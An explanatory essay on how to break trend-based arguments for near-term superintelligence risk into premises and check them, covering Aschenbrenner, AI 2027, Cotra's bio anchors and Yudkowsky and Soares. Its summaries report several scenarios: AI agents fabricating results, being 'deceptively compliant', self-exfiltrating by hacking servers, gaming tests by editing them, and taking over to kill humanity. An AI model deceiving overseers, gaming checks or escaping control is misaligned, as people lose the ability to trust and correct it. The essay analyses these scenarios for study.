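# How to assess arguments that reach superintelligence risk from trends in AI compute and research

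## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

Since about 2020, some researchers and forecasters have used measured trends in AI development to argue that AI far more capable than people will arrive soon, and probably before anyone knows how to make it safe. Much of the argument consists of numbers for how much computing power companies put into their models, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how much of their own research AI now does. Two widely read versions are *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

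The argument is, in outline, as follows. Each year, AI companies train models with several times more computing power than the year before, and better algorithms get more out of each unit of it. Models have become more capable in a fairly regular way as these inputs have grown. If the growth continues for a few more years, AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers. Companies will then run many copies of it to speed up research, and the improved AI will speed up research again, eventually leading to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the aims its developers intend, or to correct it afterwards, and companies and governments that fear losing a race will not wait for one. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could then take control away from people, or kill them. All of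 this could happen within a few years.

Each step needs its own check because the relevant evidence differs from step to step. Chip purchases and construction permits are good evidence on whether computing power is growing. They are poor evidence on whether a model that writes excellent code can also choose a good research direction, and no evidence on what a superintelligence would try to do. The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any uncertain step within it. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier steps hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

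That calculation can understate the risk, because the chain is only one route to the conclusion. If one step fails, the predicted date may be wrong but the danger can remain. For example, if growth in computing power stalls in 2028, superintelligence might still arrive in 2045, with nobody any closer to controlling it.

### Compute, algorithms and training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

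Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a third of the operations, algorithms have become three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. A company with four times the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute, slightly more than one order of magnitude.

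In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and its prediction error is called the loss. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This works best where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which is part of the job that the argument expects AI to take over.

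### What a scaling law predicts

The regularity behind the first half of the argument is the scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A simple form relates pretraining loss to training compute:

L(C) = L₀ + A · C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is training compute. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. A and a are fitted constants.

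The loss falls reliably, but slowly because the exponent a is small. OpenAI's researchers measured a at about 0.05 for language models in 2020. With a = 0.05, ten times more compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. The next factor of ten cuts 11 per cent of what remains. Halving the removable loss takes 2²⁰ times more compute, or about a million times.

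The equation predicts how well a model with a given training budget will guess text, but not what the model will be able to do. It does not specify the loss at which a model can do long division or run a research project. It also does not predict when a model will reach a given loss, because C is a number of operations, and whether companies can buy a thousand times more of them by some year depends on money, electricity and chip factories. The equation leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. It also does not predict whether a model with a low loss will pursue its developers' aims.

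### When, how fast, and with what aims

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability. Takeoff is what happens after AI can do AI research, and forecasts of it usually concern how long AI then takes to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027* both are short: AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it. But either can be short without the other. Someone might expect automated researchers in 2027 but superintelligence twenty years later, because experiments need chips and chips need factories. It is also possible to expect no automated researchers before 2050, then superintelligence within months of their arrival. People would then have decades to prepare, but almost no time to respond to how the AI systems actually turned out.

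An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A minor example is a coding agent that is rewarded when tests pass and learns to edit the tests. Catastrophic misalignment requires the same kind of gap between intended and learned aims, but in a system that people can no longer overrule.

Timeline premises are about when a capability will arrive or how fast progress will go after that. Alignment premises are about whether very capable AI will have the intended aims, or whether people can correct it if it doesn't. Every graph of compute or algorithms supports a timeline premise. Alignment premises need other evidence, and readers can easily forget this after seeing many impressive graphs.

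### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described AI that improves AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before the graphs of AI trends. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

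That proviso is an alignment premise, and Good's reasoning does not show that it would hold. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to the passages in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. That prediction was wrong, but his reasoning about machine design does not depend on it. The reasoning also doesn't help predict a new date, because it contains no rates. Nor does it establish that each generation of machines would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, which is the main subject of modern takeoff models.

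### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra supplied rates for the argument in Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*, which she released with a warning that the particular numbers were still in flux. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. She asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and in what year someone could afford that much.

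Cotra used biology to estimate the amount of compute required. For some estimates, she started with the computing capacity of the human brain and worked out how large a neural network would have to be to match it, how many examples it would need to learn from, and how many operations the training run would take. For a far larger estimate, she counted the operations in all the animal brains that lived during the evolution leading to the human brain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains in its guide to the report that Cotra spread 90 per cent of her probability over these estimates, called "anchors", and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress forward until the supply of effective compute met the requirement. The model gave roughly a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI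 by 2036 and a median of about 2050, according to Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

Those dates now look much too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but that she assumed algorithmic gains of about 30 per cent a year, while later data showed about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that does not exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

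Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold Cotra expected. As a rough illustration, suppose the distance from the best model of 2020 to transformative AI is twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth, or 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, covering that distance takes about 22 years and ends in 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, it takes under 12 years and ends in 2032. (Cotra's real model was more elaborate and used a spread of requirements.) One badly measured input moved the answer by a decade. The anchors, which critics found strange, had little effect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model's dates barely change if only the most plausible anchor is kept.

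### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, thought the method could not work whatever numbers went into it. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes the case through imaginary conversations with forecasters. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the general abilities of a human mind.) In his account the arrival date depends on three things:

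- how much computing power is available, which anyone can graph;
- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to graph;
- how much computing power AGI takes at each level of that knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

Ignorance of any one of them can ruin the forecast. Yudkowsky's example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, projected when supercomputers would reach that speed, and so expected strong AI around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed several years before 2010, but strong AI did not arrive.

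Yudkowsky argues that the brain is a poor guide to the compute a machine needs, and he draws an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in such different ways. He argues that they use computation in different ways too. He adds that because knowledge mostly accumulates and researchers look for the most efficient method available, a compute estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too high, and the arrival date based on it too late.

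A fair reply on Cotra's behalf is that her method bounds the date of AI's arrival rather than pinpointing it. If brute-force training at the scale of the brain would suffice, the year it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and cheaper methods can only make AI arrive earlier. On this reading, much of Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI sooner than Cotra's median.

Later events have partly supported both positions. Astral Codex Ten points out that the new paradigm Yudkowsky thought likely has not appeared, and that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and better algorithms, both measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky correctly expected earlier dates than Cotra did. He also remains right on his central point, that a compute trend gives a date only when combined with a figure for the compute required, which nobody has measured. Forecasters who have since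 replaced the brain-based threshold with another, such as a benchmark score, have to defend the new threshold in the same way.

None of this made Yudkowsky less worried about AI. He offers a mock law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if people knew this law was exactly true, they could not predict when the catastrophe would happen, because they do not know today's minimum, but they would know they had a serious problem.

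### The position in December 2026

Leading models can now do software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. The usual measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success, with a wide margin of error. METR, the nonprofit that measures these horizons, has since had to add much longer tasks to its tests. The models' judgment is less advanced. Newsroom America reported in November that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. By Anthropic's own figures, which relied on Claude as the rater, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under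 1 per cent in February, and did none of it with full autonomy (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Forecasters have moved their predictions earlier mainly because this automation seems to be speeding up research sooner than they expected. After METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team working without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. All of them now think it will probably come in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

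## Writing the published arguments out as numbered premises

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is more than 160 pages long, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story. Neither lists the premises of its argument, so a reader has to write them out before checking it.

The easiest way is to work backwards from the conclusion, including its date if it has one, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes control of the world by 2030." The reader asks what has to happen just before that, then what has to happen before that, until they reach something people can measure today. They then find the sentence in which the author asserts each step and copy the hedge along with the claim, because "this is plausible" and "this will happen" are different premises. Finally, they cross out each step in turn and drop any that the conclusion doesn't depend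 on. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model (the numbers that make up the trained model) in February 2027. The theft intensifies the race, but the story could end the same way without it, so it doesn't belong in the chain.

For the arguments in question, this gives seven premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Computing power and algorithms keep improving at about their recent pace. (Timeline)
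2. These inputs keep making models more capable. (Timeline)
3. By a stated date, models can do the work of AI researchers. (Timeline)
4. Automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. (Timeline)
5. The superintelligence is misaligned. (Alignment)
6. It can take control, so that people can no longer correct it. (Alignment)
7. Nobody stops it in time. (Human response)

The last premise in the list is about how companies, governments and the public respond, but they could interrupt the predicted events at any stage. A government could ban large training runs before anyone automates research, or a company could switch off a finished model it is worried about.

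### From growth to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner bases the growth premise on graphs of the previous decade. He writes that "we should expect the trend to continue" for gains from better algorithms, and he expects companies to go on building much larger computers. Together, he expects these to provide about 100,000 times more effective compute by 2027 than OpenAI's GPT-4 had in 2023. He then connects effective compute to capability: "With each OOM of effective compute, models predictably, reliably get better." (An OOM is an order of magnitude.) He calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's or engineer's job by 2027.

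He bases the date on a comparison with children, likening GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. A second jump of that size, over another four years, would take models to the level of an expert. He also expects what he calls unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote employees. Unhobbling means removing limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools. The obstacle he takes most seriously at this stage is that companies are running out of internet text to train on. He expects them to overcome it by having models generate training data and learn from practice.

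Kokotajlo and colleagues address the same subject using a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Their growth premise is that once OpenBrain's new data centres are running, "they'll be able to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP". They describe this as a thousand times more than GPT-4, but by their own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it is 500 times more. Capability then comes more from continuous training than from one enormous training run. Some data centres run copies of a model called Agent-2 to produce training data, others use the data to update it, and "Agent-2 is getting smarter every day".

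*AI 2027* places the automation of coding in March 2027, when "Agent-3 is a fast and cheap superhuman coder." OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because other things besides coding also hold research back.

Agent-3 still lacks research taste, which is the judgment to decide what to study and which experiments to run. The takeoff depends on OpenBrain's ability to "quickly churn out high-quality training environments to teach Agent-3's weak skills". If OpenBrain can teach taste this way, the rest follows within months. According to a forum summary of *AI 2027*, the next model, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher, and research runs at ten times its normal speed. But taste may be hard to train this way, because its results are slow to check. In that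 case, progress stalls at Agent-3, which provides a huge number of excellent coders but still needs people to decide what to build. A reader who doubts the scenario's speed should probably first examine the premise that taste can be trained quickly.

Aschenbrenner states the takeoff premise in his second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*: "It's strikingly plausible we'd go from AGI to superintelligence very quickly", perhaps in less than a year. He estimates that by 2027 companies will have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Experiments also need compute, which he considers the most important bottleneck, so a million times more research effort won't make research a million times faster. He still thinks a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one, is a conservative guess. If the last tenth of a researcher's job proves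 hard to automate, he expects a delay of a couple of years, with superintelligence by the end of the decade.

### Where the two accounts part

Up to this point the two texts have nearly the same structure and dates. They differ on whether the resulting superintelligence is misaligned.

In the chapter *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner writes, "Reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than we are is an unsolved technical problem." The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on scores from human raters, so it works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, no rater can say whether the code contains a security hole.

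But he also calls the problem solvable, and writes that he is "not a doomer". In his plan, people first align models that are only somewhat smarter than themselves. He thinks this has a reasonable chance of working, because judging work is easier than doing it and AI assistants can help with the judging. People then set millions of copies of those models to work on aligning the next ones. Doing all this in a year frightens him, because companies would pass very quickly from systems whose failures are harmless to systems whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

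Aschenbrenner's version of premise 5 is therefore weaker than the one in the list. He thinks the superintelligence may well be misaligned if takeoff is fast and the people in charge handle it badly. If he came to believe that takeoff would last ten years, he would have much less reason to worry about alignment. *Situational Awareness* is also not an argument that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Aschenbrenner thinks misalignment is probably not the biggest danger from AI, and he worries more about new weapons and destructive wars.

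In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers "don't have the ability to directly set the goals of any of their AIs". As they train Agent-3 to be honest, it fabricates results less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. The forum summary describes the later Agent-4 as "adversarially misaligned but deceptively compliant", meaning that it works against its makers while appearing to obey them.

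This happens in both endings of the scenario. In the slowdown ending, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) adds that outside researchers then join the work and the company goes back to designs that reason in writing people can read. The superintelligence it eventually builds serves a committee of company leaders and officials. So Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe a case in which people solve alignment quickly. They disagree with Aschenbrenner about what happens if nobody makes a special effort. He expects improved versions of current methods to mostly work on the first systems that are somewhat smarter than people, whereas in their scenario the first superhuman researcher is already hostile to its developers.

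Aschenbrenner writes that whoever controls a superintelligence will quite possibly have "enough power to seize control from pre-superintelligence forces". He compares this to Hernán Cortés conquering the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards. The comparison leaves out smallpox and Cortés's many thousands of Indigenous allies, so it is better evidence that a small force with superior technology can win if it finds help. The quoted sentence is also about people who control a superintelligence, so to get premise 6, a reader must add that an AI nobody controls could obtain the same power. Aschenbrenner does consider this possibility. He thinks armies will come to depend on these systems, which might then conspire to "cut out the humans".

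*AI 2027* separates ability from intention more carefully. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could "autonomously develop and execute plans to hack into AI servers" and install copies of itself there. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the test doesn't show whether the model would want to. In the race ending, the AI gets much of its power with people's cooperation. TBPN Digest describes a huge build-up of robot manufacturing, its speed modelled on American bomber production in the Second World War. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon.

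The remaining premise concerns human response. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously would also be terrified of coming second. But he thinks a country with a comfortable lead could stop for, say, six months at a dangerous moment. His premise 7 is therefore that nobody will stop in time if the race is close.

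In *AI 2027*, people inside the company feel in April 2027 that "OpenBrain has more important things to worry about" than whether its alignment methods work. The company later gets evidence against Agent-4, and it carries on in one ending and stops in the other. The story is identical until then, so the whole difference between extinction and survival comes from one human decision. *AI 2027* presents the scenario as a prediction and doesn't recommend either course. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a later plan from Thomas Larsen, one of its five authors, and his colleagues, which recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown so that the transition takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

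### An argument without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't predict a year, and their argument doesn't depend on one.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the growth premise, the capability premise or the date for automated research. In their place, they need only the claim that superintelligence is possible and that AI will not stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* supports this claim without using trends. It notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human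 player in three days, without studying any human games. Go has a clear winner, so this result is weaker evidence about fields such as scientific research. The argument does not need a fast takeoff either. A fast takeoff would leave people less time to react, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same outcome after a slow one.

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the misalignment premise and make it much stronger. Developers do not write aims into a modern AI system. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and whatever aims it ends up with are a by-product. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar contained energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain none. A superintelligence with accidental aims would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and people would not get a second try. They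 also keep the takeover premise and illustrate it with a story about an AI called Sable, but the argument doesn't depend on the details of the plot.

Aschenbrenner answers that deep learning has turned out to be more benign than theorists feared. For instance, models trained to behave well in English tend to behave well in French too. But he warns against assuming that evidence from today's models will hold for vastly superhuman ones. Much of the disagreement is about how far that evidence applies, which compute trends can't settle.

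The "if" in the book's title covers the premise that nobody stops superintelligence from being built. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban its development worldwide and to monitor even small clusters of advanced chips. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. This last proposal responds to the trend in algorithms, which makes a ban harder to enforce every year by letting people do with a small, easily hidden cluster what used to take an enormous one.

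Time also matters because the thesis covers superintelligence built with an understanding like today's, and that understanding can improve. In his *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* (2024), Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is probably 5 or 15 years away, and thinks that on this schedule it can only be a doomsday device. He thinks it could realistically become something better if it were 50 or 150 years away and people knew what they were doing. The conditional therefore needs no date, but turning it into a probability of catastrophe requires estimating whether superintelligence or a mature science of alignment will come first.

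The three arguments are vulnerable to different evidence. If growth in computing power stalled for a long time, that would badly weaken the parts of the first two that give dates, but the third would survive. A reliable way to give AI systems the aims their developers choose would badly weaken the third argument but not those dates.

| Premise | Kind | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
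|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs keep growing | Timeline | Yes, through 2027 | Yes, to training runs of 10²⁸ FLOP | Not needed |
| 2. Inputs buy capability | Timeline | Yes, with every order of magnitude | Yes, largely through continuous training | Not needed |
| 3. Automated AI researchers by a date | Timeline | Plausible by 2027 | During 2027 | Not needed |
| 4. Superintelligence soon after | Timeline | Within about a year, or a few at most | By early 2028 | Needed at some point, at any speed |
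| 5. It is misaligned | Alignment | A real danger, but solvable | Agent-4 is, in both endings | Almost certain with current methods |
| 6. It can take control | Alignment | Quite possibly | It does, in the race ending | Yes |
| 7. Nobody stops it | Human response | Likely if the race is close | True in one ending, false in the other | Undecided; they urge a ban |

### Mistakes in reconstruction

Authors often rely on a premise that they never state as one. A reader can find it by imagining that one premise is true and the next is false, then asking what rules this out. Aschenbrenner's graphs, for example, don't rule out that models improve with every order of magnitude of effective compute but still can't do a researcher's job in 2027. He also has to assume that getting from a smart high-school student to an AI researcher takes no more effective compute than getting from a preschooler to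 a smart high-school student. Nobody has measured either amount, and he calls comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed".

Summaries also tend to make claims stronger. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, a forum post, says that AGI leads "quickly and inevitably" to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wrote "strikingly plausible" in one place, and in another that a transition of a few years at most should be the "mainline expectation". The second phrase is stronger, but both fall well short of inevitable. The difference matters when a reader multiplies the probabilities of the premises, because treating a premise with a 60 per cent probability as certain raises the final figure by two-thirds.

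A scenario has to give one version of every event, so some of its details will probably be wrong. If it contains ten independent details, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Wrong details in *AI 2027* are therefore to be expected, and one damages the argument only if it belongs to one of the seven premises. It is also a mistake to dismiss the scenario as fiction, because Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal is predictive accuracy, although they call it one of many possible futures. They wrote two endings from roughly the same premises, so quoting only the race ending as their forecast leaves out the other. In his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his account the "single most likely scenario", which means it could be likelier than any other and still be unlikely, and he expects to have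 got important parts of it wrong.

The same is true of a year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. (They have changed their dates several times since.) The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50 per cent. It usually falls after the most likely year in forecasts like these, because AI can arrive decades late but can't arrive before today. Here is an invented forecast from early 2025:

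- 2026: 8 per cent
- 2027: 20 per cent
- 2028: 17 per cent
- 2029: 12 per cent
- all later years together, or never: 43 per cent, spread thinly

The most likely year of arrival is 2027, but the median is in 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 28 per cent. Someone who mistakes 2027 for the median will think that chance is about 50 per cent, and will also think the forecast has failed if nothing has happened by 2028.

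Finally, a word can change its meaning partway through the argument, most often "AGI". In Aschenbrenner's first chapter, it means models that are as smart as experts and can work alongside people as colleagues. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, takes him to mean AI that can do complex knowledge work in general at or above the human level. But in the second chapter, Aschenbrenner allows that the first AGIs may be unable to automate some kinds of work other than AI research, so there the word means little more than an automated AI researcher.

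AGI in the narrow sense is enough to start a takeoff, and the evidence from coding and mathematics supports that sense best. Taking control of the world requires much more, such as persuading generals, running factories and making weapons. Aschenbrenner connects the two by claiming that automated researchers would soon remove any remaining limitations. That may be right, but it is a separate premise, and it is easy to miss when "AGI" refers to both levels of ability. Each step of the argument should therefore replace "AGI" with a description of the work the system can do at that point.

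## Measuring growth in compute and algorithms

The growth premise is usually a claim about effective compute, E:

E = C × A

C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting year. Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add.

Outsiders estimate C in two ways. If a developer discloses enough about a model, outsiders multiply the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) active at any one time by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion fragments, comes to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Otherwise they start from the chips. If 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and are 40 per cent busy for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.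 Leading companies now keep most of these numbers secret, so outside estimates of their models involve a lot of guessing.

Researchers can't measure A directly, so they infer it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. A therefore includes better training data and anything else that raised scores without adding compute. The common claim that capability follows effective compute fairly closely is then partly circular, because A is measured as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain.

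### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner expects compute and algorithms each to add half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined factor of ten. Over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, that gives roughly the five orders of magnitude, or factor of 100,000, that he predicts.

At this pace, with compute and algorithms each adding half an order of magnitude a year, five orders of magnitude take five years. If compute growth halves and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the total falls to 0.75 orders a year, and five orders take 6.7 years. If compute stops growing altogether, five orders take ten years, provided that algorithms improve just as fast without growth in compute.

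The sum leaves out his third term, unhobbling, which includes training a model to reason before it answers. This term is the hardest to measure because the same change can help a lot on one task and hardly at all on another. Reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's score on a school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent with no extra pretraining. An OpenAI agent that operates a web browser scored 87 per cent on one browsing test and 58 per cent on another.

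Expressing such gains in orders of magnitude requires estimating how much more pretraining would have had the same effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about tenfold for the move to reasoning models, which also cost much more to run. For some abilities, no sensible estimate is possible because more pretraining wouldn't produce them. For example, training a chatbot on more text wouldn't enable it to open files if it couldn't already.

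Estimates can also count the same gain twice. A benchmark score reflects everything a company did to a model, including its reasoning training, so an estimate of A based on benchmarks already includes much of the gain from unhobbling. Adding another half an order of magnitude for unhobbling would overstate the total.

### The figures a year later

In June 2025, a forum writer checked Aschenbrenner's figures against public data and concluded that they were broadly right.

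| Item | Aschenbrenner's figure | Public data in June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 3.2 times more each year | xAI's Grok 3 more than twice the trend; recent OpenAI and Anthropic models 1.6 to 3 times below it | Mixed |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 times more each year | 1.6 to 6 times | Held, with wide uncertainty |
| Unhobbling | Counted by the auditor as 3.2 times a year | 1.6 to 8 times | Little more than a guess |
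| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 H100 chips or the equivalent | 100,000 to 150,000 | Lagged |
| AI investment in 2025 | About $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four companies, not all of it for AI | Held |
| AI chips made in 2025 | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million | Roughly held |
| AI's share of the chipmaker TSMC's advanced production | Around 15 per cent | 6 to 7 per cent | Lagged |
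| AI's share of US electricity | About 3 per cent | 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, including capacity not yet running | Roughly held |
| AI revenue | Doubling every six months | Passed $10 billion a year at Microsoft, then grew more slowly than predicted | Several months behind |

Two of the auditor's verdicts look too generous. The auditor counted the TSMC share as on target although it was less than half the predicted figure. The verdict on algorithms relies on an estimate that spreads combined published gains of 3.5 to 10 times over 15 months, but GPT-4 had been out for 27 months by then. Over 27 months, the same gains come to about 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, slightly below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Some of the gains came from papers on new optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training), and one reader replied that many optimisers are said to bring big savings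 but few companies adopt them.

Companies were spending about as much as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they used fewer chips in any single training run than he expected. The smaller runs matter more to his argument than the total spending, because effective compute is measured for the training of one model.

### Training compute since then

That gap has widened. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, which is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate. But a data centre's size only limits how large a training run could be, and companies can use the same chips for experiments or for serving customers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training compute for notable models was growing 4.1 times a year. In February 2026, however, Anson Ho wrote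 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss while discussing ways to limit the speed of AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used under 10²⁶ operations. Aschenbrenner's trend line, which starts from GPT-4, reaches about 9 × 10²⁶ in mid-2026, so most of that year's Claude models were far below it even though Anthropic was at or near the front of the field.

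Kaplan also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining, but o3, which OpenAI trained to reason, scores 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into a single number. Anthropic ran some of those tests under different conditions, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

The 10²⁶ figure has limits as evidence. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But it applies only to "most" models, which may not include the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind AI models, replied that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. The figure also doesn't cover other companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors but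 says it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also says that outsiders have generally overestimated Claude's training compute. The 2025 audit, for example, used a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic may already have been further below the trend than the audit suggested.

### How fast algorithms improve

For years the standard estimate was that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. It came from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining.

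A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes within families that share the same data and methods, to find out how much extra compute alone raises capability. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. The leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so matching a year of those gains through compute alone would take e^1.77, or about 5.9, times as much compute.

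In the same data, leading models improved by 0.55 points a year in total, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from algorithms and would have happened with training compute held constant.

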